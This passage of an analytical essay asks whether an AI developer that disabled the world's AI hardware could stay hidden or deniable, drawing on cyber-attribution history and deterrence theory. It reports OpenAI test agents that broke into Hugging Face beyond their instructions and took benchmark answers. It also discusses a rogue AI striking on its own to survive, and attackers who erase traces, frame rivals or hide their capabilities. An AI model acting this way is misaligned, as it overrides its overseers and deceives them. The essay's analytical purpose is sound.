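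The stolen data gave outsiders one clue to the attacker's identity. Help Net Security reported that the agents took three partial sets of answers to CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, although they were being tested on a different benchmark, ExploitGym. Few criminals would want benchmark answers, so an investigator might have guessed that the thief was a model being tested, or somebody who wanted a model to look good. Every developer that used such benchmarks would still have been a suspect.

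The agents' ability was another clue. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told The Korea Times that this was the highest level of autonomy yet seen in the use of a language model for hacking, but he said so after OpenAI had come forward. On the evidence available on 16 July, Hugging Face considered an open-weight model a real possibility, and by then the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the leaders at cyber tasks. A short list of leading developers would have included OpenAI, but nobody could have justified limiting the suspects to that list.

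Even OpenAI's announcement left much unexplained. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days later Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was still asking whether the two models had colluded. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to check its findings and let Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models, assess how the models had behaved. The company had little reason to claim an embarrassing attack it hadn't committed, so people needed this outside work mainly to learn what had happened inside the company, rather than to believe that it was responsible.

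Two other incidents in 2026 took longer to become known. OpenAI learned only in August that an online portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, had been accessed in June, and Google confirmed in September that breaches had taken place in May. It is unclear from these dates whether the victims noticed anything or suspected anyone at the time. In both cases, as with Hugging Face, an AI company's own statement or investigation was an important source of information for outsiders. Such evidence is available only if the company is willing to investigate and disclose what it finds, and a developer that had planned a strike would be unwilling to do either.

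### From these cases to a worldwide strike

Capability helped most with Stuxnet, where it reduced the suspects to a few governments. It did not identify the attacker in any of these cases. Investigators or journalists got the name from internet providers, officials who talked, a rented yacht or the attacker's own records. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016), written from practitioners' point of view, describes attribution as a combination of technical indicators, "mistakes, overlaps, and luck". According to an article on the website E-International Relations, intelligence agencies have often identified suspects more by clandestine and diplomatic means than by technical ones.

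A handful of famous cases cannot show how often reasoning from capability succeeds. People remember Solar Sunrise because the answer was surprising, and they would have forgotten it if Iraq had been guilty. Unsolved attacks can't be counted, because there is no known culprit to compare with the first guess. The mistaken guesses in the known cases all left out possible suspects. After Solar Sunrise and Nord Stream, observers thought the attack was harder than it was, so they considered too few suspects. Hugging Face considered a wide range of people who might have misused a model, but not a developer that had lost control of one. This pattern matters less for an attack that really is as hard as it looks, and nobody could melt GPUs around the world with a chartered boat or an old software flaw.

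None of the attacks was close in scale to a worldwide strike. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and Stuxnet targeted a single plant. The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, one of the largest destructive cyberattacks that Rid and Buchanan discuss, disabled 30,000 workstations at once, but they all belonged to that company, and an insider may have helped. A worldwide strike would reach much further, so its list of suspects should be shorter than in any of these cases.

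The other evidence might be harder to get, because much of it has come from attackers who operated repeatedly. Careless hackers reuse servers and tools, so researchers can connect one operation with another until somebody makes a revealing mistake. Publicity can produce more clues, because the attackers have to shut their operation down. When Kaspersky exposed a Spanish-speaking espionage group in 2014, the group dismantled its network within an hour, and Rid and Buchanan note that the manner of such a shutdown can suggest what kind of organisation is behind it. If a developer struck only once, with a system it had never used against anyone, investigators would have no earlier operations to compare, and the developer might have nothing left to shut down.

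The strike would also deprive investigators of AI, one of their best tools. Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. After a strike on nearly all AI hardware, few investigators would have machines that could run it.

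Investigators of a worldwide attack would have far more people and money than Hugging Face did. Rid and Buchanan think even skilled attackers reliably make mistakes. But they also say that a more skilled attacker takes longer to identify, and that in a crisis political decisions may have to come before the investigation is finished. American prosecutors took more than two and a half years to charge anyone over the Olympics attack, and almost three years passed between the Nord Stream explosions and the first arrest. Governments afraid of a second strike would probably have to decide what to do within days, when the attacker's apparent capability might be most of their evidence.

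## How the author might still stay hidden or deniable

In the first days after a worldwide strike, governments could work out who was responsible from capability alone only if no other explanation fitted what they saw. This is the fourth premise of the argument against anonymity, but several other explanations are possible, from a supplier's mistake to an AI acting on its own. Even if every government identified the attacker, the attacker might refuse to admit anything.

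### Could the failure pass for an accident?

On 19 July 2024, a single supplier, CrowdStrike, accidentally crashed Microsoft Windows computers around the world with a faulty update. The update hit 8.5 million devices, according to Doan and Day (2024) in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024) explains that only machines online during the 78 minutes between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC were at risk.

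Baliga and colleagues mention that while Stuxnet was damaging the centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or a saboteur among their own people. The owners of failed AI hardware might reasonably suspect the same causes. If the attack came through a trusted supplier, its first signs might look just like a supplier's error.

An attack would probably not resemble an accident like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage for long. That outage affected less than 1 per cent of Windows devices and did them no permanent harm. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running its software were back online by 29 July. The cause was also easy to trace, because the affected machines all ran the same company's product. After a worldwide strike, investigators would find ruined chips of every make and age,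 in data centres with different owners and suppliers, while ordinary computers in the same buildings still worked. The main thing the ruined machines had in common would be their use for AI, and it is hard to think of an accident that would damage only those machines.

The earlier calculation gave a 9 per cent probability that nobody had attacked, assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that looked like the strike. If the pattern of damage reduced the chance of such an accident to one in 100,000, the probability that nobody had attacked would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

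Someone can usually find the mistake behind a real accident. CrowdStrike said on the day of its outage that it was not a cyberattack, and published a technical account of the error within three weeks. If no supplier could explain the failure of the world's AI hardware after a month, few people would still believe it was an accident. They would believe it longest if most of the ruined chips came from one manufacturer, which might sincerely blame itself.

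A government that already feared a rival would destroy its AI hardware could instead mistake a genuine fault for an attack. The Democratic National Committee made a similar mistake in 2018, when it told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to imitate a Russian attack.

### Putting the blame on another suspect

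Baliga and colleagues extend their model of deterrence to include false flags. One attacker, the mimic, can make its attack look like someone else's, and it chooses whom to copy with the aim of facing the least retaliation. The other actors differ in how often they attack, how easily victims notice their attacks, how reliably the evidence points to them, and how easy they are to copy. They prove that, other things being equal, the mimic copies an actor more if that actor ranks higher on any of these traits.

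A mimic benefits from copying an aggressive actor, since everyone already suspects that actor. More surprisingly, the mimic also prefers actors who are easy to identify. When such an actor really does attack, the evidence nearly always points to it, so observers who see that evidence have less reason to look for another explanation. The table below illustrates this with invented figures and ignores accidents and other suspects. The mimic has a 0.01 chance of attacking and its forgery succeeds half the time, so the chance of an attack with a successful forgery is 0.005.

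| Actor to whom the evidence points | Its chance of attacking | Chance that its own attack would leave this evidence | Probability that the mimic is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, easy to identify | 0.03 | 0.9 | 16% |
| Aggressive, hard to identify | 0.03 | 0.3 | 36% |
| Peaceful, easy to identify | 0.005 | 0.9 | 53% |

A leading AI developer could be a very attractive actor to frame. Its best system is famous, and any public talk of pivotal acts would add to the suspicion. The more people believe that only the leader could carry out a worldwide strike, the safer a rival would be if it had secretly caught up. That rival might not need to forge evidence, because observers would blame the leader anyway.

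Observers can learn to allow for this. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation that had used computers in China to break into government and commercial networks in many countries. They wrote that the Chinese government might be responsible, but that another state might instead be working from inside China to mislead investigators. Baliga and his co-authors think such doubts help to explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China. An actor that others often imitate can therefore claim it was framed, whether or not it is guilty.

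A false flag cannot frame an actor that observers believe is incapable of the attack, as the forgery at the 2018 Winter Olympics suggested. In 2016 someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker who had broken into the Democratic National Committee's servers. American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him. The story was believable for a while because a talented individual might have broken into those servers, but nobody would believe that a lone hacker had ruined AI hardware in every country.

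A false flag would therefore mostly move blame from one member of the short list to another. If the list has only one name, the attacker has nobody to frame, except perhaps a secret project that observers cannot rule out. Once several developers have caught up, forged evidence could determine which of them is blamed.

### When someone else used the tool

Russian hackers have broken into organisations in the Middle East with Iranian tools, according to the US National Security Agency. An analyst who recognised the tools and assumed Iranians were using them would have been wrong. Investigators could make the same mistake after a strike on AI hardware if a proxy or a thief had used a developer's system.

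A government might, for example, give the job to a group it could disown. *Honing Cyber Attribution* uses a formal model and finds that this is worthwhile under narrower conditions than people usually think. Delegating works best when private hackers are already skilled and agree with the government, which then only has to refrain from prosecuting them. A well-defended target requires more help and direction from the sponsor, and investigators can discover each kind of help. For the hardest targets, the government may do better to carry out the attack itself.

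Even a modest operation can lead back to its sponsor. In January 2024 American prosecutors charged three people over a plot to murder an Iranian dissident and his companion. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment* attributes the plot to Iran's intelligence ministry.

AI hardware worldwide would be the hardest target of all, so on this reasoning nobody would delegate the attack. But the reasoning assumes that a sponsor needs long cooperation to make up for its proxy's lack of skill. A sponsor with a sufficiently capable AI could supply the skill by handing over that system once, and the two might hardly need further contact. The danger of doing so would probably deter it. *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that proxies whose aims differ from their sponsor's will pursue their own, and few governments would want to give a group they did not control a system that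 could disable hardware everywhere, including their own.

Identifying the system used in the attack may not identify the attacker, because a thief or a disloyal employee could have used it without the developer's approval. Suppose investigators are certain which developer's system was used, and they give the developer's management a weight of 0.005, a thief 0.003 and a disloyal employee 0.001. With these invented numbers, the probability that the management is guilty is only 56 per cent. A developer that claimed its system had been stolen would be admitting to terrible security, but it would much rather admit to that than to the attack.

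A host state might be able to disown its developer in a similar way. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles, a state is responsible for private conduct that it directs or controls, or that it later acknowledges and adopts. A government that had known nothing of the strike could arguably become responsible if it then seized the system and kept the advantage.

### An AI that acted without orders

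Investigators might trace the strike to the right developer but wrongly assume that someone there had decided on it. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to achieve the objective of a test, though no employee had told them to. A more capable system, given the general aim of preventing dangerous AI, might conclude that it should disable everyone's chips, even though its developer had chosen only the aim.

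*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a research organisation, in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025), a newsletter, says that the suspects ranged from China to terrorists to a rogue AI, and that each implied a radically different response. A week into the scenario, intelligence agencies concluded that self-replicating AI software was attacking on its own. Real agencies might take much longer to reach that conclusion, and some governments might never accept it.

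An AI that wanted to survive would have reason to spare the hardware it ran on. If a strike spared one developer's data centres, the attacker could therefore be a rogue AI protecting itself, as well as a developer protecting its lead. If the strike spared nothing, a rogue AI would need either somewhere hidden to run or an aim it valued more than its own survival.

Rivals might be more lenient towards a developer that had lost control. Criminal law often distinguishes intended harm from harm caused by carelessness. In 1988 Robert Morris released one of the first internet worms, which was supposed to measure the size of the network. A programming error made it spread so aggressively that it disabled many computers. An American court still convicted him, but gave him probation instead of prison.

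Rivals would have a similar reason for restraint, because punishment deters people from deciding to attack, and in this case nobody had decided to. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, this would reduce the benefit of retaliating. If the benefit fell from 0.3 to 0.1, a government would have to be 90 per cent sure of guilt before retaliating, instead of 70 per cent. Punishing the developer would still have some value as a warning to others to control their systems.

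Leniency toward a developer whose AI had acted alone would give any developer that had ordered a strike a reason to claim the same. Most of the evidence about what the AI had been told would be in the developer's own records. Foreign governments would look for signs of planning, such as reserve machines bought months earlier. They might find it safest to insist that somebody shut the AI down whichever story was true, and to postpone any argument about punishment.

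*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) refers to Jason Healey's scale of ten degrees of state responsibility for cyberattacks. A less involved state has less control over the result and can deny involvement more easily. A strike by an AI could be hard to place on that scale, even for people who had read every document. Managers might have encouraged the AI to think about stopping rivals, ignored a warning that it was doing more than thinking, or given it access it did not need.

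### An attacker that leaves no traces

An AI able to disable hardware worldwide might also be very good at deleting records or fabricating evidence against someone else. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra much weaker at evasion than at breaking in, but a future system might not have this weakness. So suppose that concealment is perfect.

Investigators would still suspect those with the capability and motive. In the original example with four suspects, erasing all the evidence would leave the probability that the leader was guilty at 49 per cent. Concealment would remove clues that might have confirmed the suspicion or cleared someone.

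An attack that leaves no usable trace could even increase suspicion of the leader. Suppose the chance of leaving no usable trace is 0.5 for the leader and 0.1 for each of the others, because the leader has the best AI. The absence of traces then raises the probability that the leader was responsible from 49 to 83 per cent.

To avoid being identified, the attacker would have to deceive observers about who was capable of the attack. A developer could do this by keeping its best system secret or by fabricating evidence that exaggerated a rival's capability. If observers put the rival state's chance of being able to strike at 0.4 instead of 0.1, the leader's share in the example would fall to 26 per cent and the rival state's would rise above 60 per cent. Exaggerating a rival's capability would remove the limit on false flags, since an attacker could make an incapable actor look capable before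 framing it.

That deception would be much harder than deleting a record. Governments learn about AI projects from satellite images, electricity use, employees and spies, and the false story would have to agree with all of these sources. The developer's own staff would also know what their system could do. The inference from capability is therefore fairly reliable even if the attacker is very good at covering its tracks, but much less reliable if it has managed to conceal its capabilities.

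### Known, but never admitted

The attacker may not need anonymity. In *Grey is the new black*, the intelligence scholars Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that people wrongly assume covert action has to be secret. They call an operation apparent if others can see who is responsible, and acknowledged if the responsible state admits it. A plausibly deniable operation is neither apparent nor acknowledged. Many famous operations, including American support for the Afghan resistance in the 1980s, were apparent but unacknowledged, and Cormac and Aldrich call these implausibly deniable.

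British officials drew the same distinction in the 1960s. In an untraceable operation, Britain's part "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved". In a deniable one, there might be reasonable evidence against Britain, but it could still be politically feasible for ministers to deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations. The targets were not always deceived. President Nasser of Egypt, for example, sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret campaign against his interests in Yemen.

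The argument from capability makes an untraceable strike less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a deniable one. Cormac and Aldrich describe several advantages of denying an operation that everyone believes you carried out. Official silence gives opponents a way to avoid escalation. It helped prevent a crisis in February 2018, for example, after dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. Doubt also slows alliances that have to agree on a response. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) argues that better attribution has greatly strengthened NATO's collective response to such operations, and that Russia has reacted by exploiting operations that others can identify but that it does not acknowledge.

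An attacker may want others to disbelieve its denial. According to Cormac and Aldrich, Israel's unacknowledged strike on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 was also meant as a warning to Iran, and the warning depended on nobody believing the denials. An attacker that destroyed the world's AI hardware might similarly want anyone considering rebuilding it to know who would object.

This kind of deniability suits states better than companies, because a host state can raid a developer on a private suspicion. In a country with independent courts, the company would have some protection after the raid. Egloff and Smeets point out that the rule of law requires investigators not to prejudge who committed a crime, and that a public accusation can interfere with a trial. A prosecutor would be unlikely to win a conviction just by showing that the defendant was one of the few people able to commit the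 crime.

### Would the victims keep the secret too?

Sometimes the victim helps the attacker deny involvement. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent between 40,000 and 70,000 people to fight in the air war against American forces and their allies. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 aircraft. American intelligence soon found out, but the US government chose to say nothing. The political scientist Austin Carson, who begins his book *Secret Wars* with this case, calls such behaviour collusion, though according to Lawfare's review he mostly means tacit cooperation.

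In *Austin Carson* (2019), an E-International Relations interview about the book, Carson explains that enemies would cooperate in this way because both want to keep a limited war from growing. If the public learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, it might demand retaliation that neither government wanted. Silence reduces those demands and signals to the other side that a government wants to keep the war limited. Carson compares this to a theatre where the rival governments can see backstage but their publics see only the performance.

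In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a collection of reviews, John Schuessler says that the theory correctly explains the outcome and the process in 12 of the book's 16 historical cases. Governments might apply the same logic to a strike on AI hardware. If American agencies concluded that China was responsible, or Chinese agencies concluded that the United States was, their leaders might prefer an endless investigation to a public accusation that committed them to war.

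Damage on this scale would make that restraint harder to maintain. Carson limits the theory to sustained interventions in limited wars and says that secrecy in peacetime operations or isolated raids often has other causes. Schuessler adds that great powers kept these wars quiet because they could tolerate losing them, and he would not expect the same in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. A government that had just lost nearly all its AI hardware might also be unwilling to accept defeat.

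The public would also know much more about the attack than it knew about the Korean air war. Nobody could hide the damage, so only the attacker's identity could stay secret. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, points out that leaders who respond in secret risk looking weak, especially in a democracy. That risk would be severe if voters had seen their country's data centres fail and heard no accusation from their government.

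The number of victims may be the greatest obstacle to governments keeping quiet about who was responsible. Weeks notes that, on Carson's account, a government is more likely to keep quiet when others do too. In Korea, the decision to keep quiet mattered mainly to two superpowers. After a worldwide strike, dozens of governments, cloud companies and private security researchers might have their own evidence, and any of them could publish it. Egloff and Smeets warn that governments often cannot control such disclosures. Control would be even harder here because a journalist can infer likely suspects from the capability the attack revealed and a list of leading developers, without any secret documents.

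Newspapers might name a suspect before any government made an official accusation. According to Egloff and Smeets, a government deciding whether to accuse someone publicly should consider how certain it is, what intelligence sources it would expose, how serious the attack was, what relations it has with the accused, and what it could do next. The severity of a worldwide strike would be a strong reason to make an accusation. A case based on capability would also expose few secret sources, because much of it would rest on public knowledge. The other considerations could be reasons to delay, particularly if the accused might strike again.

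A government can benefit from delaying a public accusation even when its evidence is excellent, so its silence does not show that it has failed to identify the attacker. On 13 April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents with hacking equipment in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Netherlands did not announce this until 4 October, and used the intervening months to prepare a joint campaign with Britain and the United States. Within a day of the announcement, seventeen other states and two international organisations had supported the three countries in some way.

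Governments might well keep quiet for weeks or months after a strike on AI hardware while they compared evidence and looked for a response that would not provoke another attack. It seems much less likely that all of them would stay silent for years. Egloff and Smeets caution that if states tolerate an act for long enough, others may conclude that they accept it as legitimate. Few governments would want to accept that a foreign developer or state has the right to destroy their AI hardware.

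An accusation would also have less force against an attacker that was proud of the attack. Egloff and Smeets observe that a government can name some actors without shaming them, because the act fits the image those actors want. A developer that believed it had saved humanity from extinction might feel no shame either, and might claim responsibility once it felt safe.

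## What the revealed capability would tell rivals about further danger

A developer that had disabled the world's AI hardware could safely claim responsibility only if other governments could not punish it or did not dare to. They would have to judge what else it could do. They would know from the strike that it could disable nearly all AI hardware in every country, and could therefore do anything easier that required the same means. They would not know how much more it could do, because it might have used everything it had or only a small part.

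### What else the attacker could do

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky remarked that machines able to melt GPUs could probably melt other things. They would already have to search the whole Earth for GPUs without harming people or vital infrastructure, so changing the target would add little difficulty.

One sceptic in the same discussion unintentionally gave a reason to agree with him. The sceptic asked how the machines would know what a computer was, and thought it would be very hard to make them destroy some computers but not others. Causing a catastrophe that set civilisation back a generation seemed fairly straightforward by comparison. If selective destruction is harder, an attacker that had melted only GPUs would have shown more control than it would need to melt everything containing a chip, including most modern weapons, telephone networks and power stations.

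The other three routes to a worldwide strike would tell rivals less.

| Route | What else the same ability would threaten | Whether victims could remove the threat |
|---|---|---|
| New physical technology | Almost any equipment the machines could reach | Not until they understood the machines |
| Global cyber operation | Communications, power grids and any weapons that depend on computers an intruder could reach | They could repair the flaws used, but the attacker might find others |
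| Supplier's access | Other equipment from the same supplier | Yes, by replacing the supplier or ending its access |
| Military force | Anything within range, as rivals already knew | Only by disarming or defeating the attacker |

Even if the attack used new physical technology, the minimum capability it would prove is lower than it first appears. Yudkowsky's machines work on the Earth's surface, so melted GPUs would not prove that the attacker could find a submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the deep ocean.

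A cyber attacker that had broken into thousands of differently built data centres could probably also break into many power companies and telephone networks. Nuclear weapons may be harder to reach. Wildeford and Delaney think states could probably harden their nuclear systems enough to survive cyberattacks by an advanced AI, and so could still retaliate against a rival that was ahead of them. A government that had trusted its data centres' defences before the strike might be less sure that its nuclear systems would survive.

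If a chip maker disabled its own chips, the attack would reveal nothing about whether it could damage other companies' equipment. But an intruder that broke into the chip maker might break into other suppliers too, so rivals would need to know which of the two was responsible before they could judge the danger.

### Could the attacker's restraint reassure anyone?

An attacker that could melt power stations but melted only GPUs might have wanted only to stop dangerous AI. Or it might have been taking the first step towards domination, since rival AI systems would be the most serious obstacle. Both kinds of attacker would have reason to destroy GPUs first, so observers could learn little about the attacker's intentions from its choice of target.

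Suppose observers at first think the attacker is equally likely to fear only AI or to want to dominate. They expect an attacker that fears only AI to spare everything except AI hardware 95 per cent of the time, and one that wants to dominate to do so 60 per cent of the time at this early stage. With these invented figures, seeing that everything else had survived would raise the probability that the attacker fears only AI from 50 per cent to just 61 per cent.

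Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models mathematically when one side can convince another that it is trustworthy. One way is to send a costly signal, an action that is expensive or risky for whoever takes it. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The signal must therefore be an action that an untrustworthy actor would usually refuse to take.

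Leaving power stations alone does not meet this condition, because an attacker that hoped to rule would also want them working. Dismantling the AI in front of foreign inspectors comes much closer. If an attacker that only feared AI would do this half the time, and one that wanted to dominate would do it one time in 20, the probability that the attacker only feared AI would rise from 61 to 94 per cent.

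A sincere attacker might still refuse because, without its AI, it could not stop other people from rebuilding and would lose its protection against arrest or attack. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a disagreement about whether well-meaning states can always find signals that give up enough to be credible but not too much to risk. Its laboratory experiments strongly supported the direction of the effects that Kydd's theory predicts. But a laboratory cannot reproduce the risk to an attacker's freedom or survival, and if the attacker gave up only what it could safely lose, others might not believe it.

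Some governments might ignore even a good signal. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance the least, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart. If officials react the same way, a developer that dismantled its AI would mainly reassure governments that already thought well of it.

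### Why an anonymous attacker cannot give assurances

Rivals would have little reason to believe the attacker if it announced that it would destroy nothing else. As Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a state that loses nothing by making a statement will say whatever gets it the best treatment, regardless of its real intentions, so the listener learns nothing.

His example is a warning rather than a promise. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely disregarded such warnings because they knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

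Fearon lists five common ways for a state to make its statements costly. It can build weapons, mobilise troops, sign an alliance, support troops abroad, or ensure that its leaders would suffer politically at home if they went back on their word. An attacker could do some of these things in secret, but then nobody would connect them with its statement.

Rivals could not rely on an anonymous promise, which might come from the attacker, a prankster or another government hoping to calm everyone down. The attacker could perhaps prove that it wrote the promise without giving its name, but it still could not invite inspectors, and nobody would know whom to punish if it broke the promise.

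Innocent developers would suffer too. Until rival governments knew who the attacker was, they would have to assume that any developer they suspected might be able to disable their power grids.

### Deterrence or seizure

The reader who had asked Yudkowsky about government backing expected larger states to seize the AGI from a small ally such as Singapore. Yudkowsky replied that Singapore would look much less attractive to threaten if it were allied with "another world power that can find and melt arbitrary objects", by which he meant the team itself.

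Both predictions start from the AI's capability. The more the AI could do, the more dangerous it would be to attack its owner, and the more valuable the AI would be to anyone who took it. A forum commenter has described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A group with unlimited technical ability would not need political support, but any realistic plan would need some of each, and less of one would require more of the other. Yudkowsky's reply assumes the team has enough technical ability to make up for the weakness of its only ally.

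Political scientists have studied a similar choice, in which states can accommodate a rising state or attack it while they still can. Fearon argues that because war harms both sides, there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem, meaning that one side cannot bind itself to keep the agreement later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, describes a rising state that would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future strength, and a declining state that would like to accept the guarantee. Both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may go to war immediately.

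Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. After a strike on AI hardware, governments could likewise act against a developer that they did not expect to attack anything else, just because they believed that the sole owner of advanced AI could soon dictate terms to them.

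The states in Fearon's model understand each other's motives perfectly, so better evidence of good intentions would not solve the problem. But the model assumes that the rising state will demand whatever its strength allows. An attacker that wanted nothing further would not do that, though its rivals would also have to trust its successors and anyone who might take the AI from it.

### How large and how fast a shift in power

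Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose that the winner of a war eliminates the loser and takes everything the two states had been dividing, except for a fraction d that the fighting destroys. The rising state would win with probability p if war came now, and with probability p + Δ if it came later. If the states care enough about the future, the declining state does better to attack at once when

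Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting before its chances get worse, and the right side is what the war would destroy. If the war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, the rising state's chance of winning has to increase by more than 25 percentage points for an attack to make sense. If it would destroy two fifths, the increase has to be more than 67 points. A war that would destroy half or more is never worthwhile in the model, because no probability can rise by more than 100 points.

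By this rule, governments should be very reluctant to start a nuclear war over a strike on AI hardware, however frightened they were, but much readier to use less destructive methods such as a raid, theft or quiet sabotage. If an operation would destroy only 1 per cent of what was at stake, an expected shift of little more than one percentage point would justify it.

The shift must also lie in the future. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, and a developer backed by its host state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning just after its strike and a 90 per cent chance a year later. The expected increase of 50 points exceeds the 20 points lost to war, so rivals should attack within the year. If the strike had already raised the developer's chance to 90 per cent, it could rise by at most 10 points more, and rivals would do better to accept its terms. The theory can therefore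 support either the reader or Yudkowsky, depending on how much of the developer's rise has already happened.

The speed at which power shifts matters because a rising state can make concessions to its rivals while it is still weak. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more from one period to the next than the two sides would save by not fighting. A strike would change the balance within days, leaving no time for concessions. After that, an attacker that had to build new data centres before doing anything else might grow slowly enough to negotiate, but one whose AI could improve itself on the machines it had kept might not.

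Fearon mentions that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory often let their rivals gain some too. A developer could share its AI in the same way, but it would then be giving others the kind of system it had destroyed their hardware to stop them from building. If it switched the AI off instead, it could not stop them from building their own.

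A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Its author thinks that a country which developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, after which the rest of the world could not hold it to any treaty. The post suggests two possible remedies: AI that detects lies, so leaders could prove they meant to keep an agreement, and AI that would refuse to help its host country disempower other nations. A developer would have trouble offering the second remedy if its AI had just destroyed most of the world's AI hardware, even if the AI had refused to do anything worse.

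### Would clearer knowledge of the danger keep the peace?

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. A successful strike would remove some of that uncertainty, which might make rivals less likely to fight. The LessWrong post predicts that shared knowledge of AI capabilities would reduce the risk of war in general, but it also warns that a country that learned more about a rival's AI might become more worried and more willing to fight.

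Powell gives a historical example of that danger. In the 1930s, British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. War came after they had learned more. Shortly before it began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Governments that had put off confronting a leading developer because they doubted its abilities might likewise stop waiting once they had seen its AI at work.

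The attacker and its rivals might also each fear that the other would strike first. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both sides would have a reason to hurry if the attacker had to act first to disable its rivals' weapons and they had to act first to destroy its remaining machines. Fearon doubts that this pressure often causes wars by itself, but he thinks it makes other causes worse by reducing the number of agreements that both sides would keep. Powell treats it as another case of shifting power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

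Powell also describes states that go to war because peace is too expensive. A state that would have to pay for strong defences indefinitely may prefer one attempt to remove the threat. Governments that feared a second strike would have to protect their power stations and communications as well as their new data centres, without knowing which kind of attack to expect. After some years of this, attacking the developer might look cheaper.

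### Whether the attacker could do it again

Yudkowsky's prediction depends on the attacker still having the ability it has shown. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain that a new tank or missile still works after an enemy learns about it, but that some secret capabilities may not work at all once the enemy knows about them. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because the Soviet Union could have responded by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

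Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask how unusual it is and how easily the enemy could counter it. They conclude that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when they doubt that their adversary can respond. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. It was valuable and easy to counter, so the Americans kept it secret. In 1983, by contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the American government revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. That ability was not unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its procedures.

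An attacker that relied on a few unknown software flaws would have a capability of the CANOPY WING type, which it could hardly use as a threat beforehand. If it described the flaws, its rivals would repair them, and if it only said it could disable their hardware, they would probably not believe it. Japan had a similar difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Fearon writes that Russian leaders were confident of winning and believed Japan would not dare to attack, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it struck immediately. Japan could not prove to Russia that its chances were this good without revealing plans that depended on surprise. Rivals of a leading developer might likewise get no convincing warning before the strike.

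After the strike, rivals could find and repair the flaws, then punish the attacker without fearing another attack by the same means. But if the attacker's AI had a general ability to find new flaws, the attacker would keep that ability however many flaws were repaired. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, which reviews Green and Long's later article, points out that the Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to complete a task, not the equipment used for it. In a cyber strike, the capability is the skill of finding flaws, and a particular flaw is part of the equipment.

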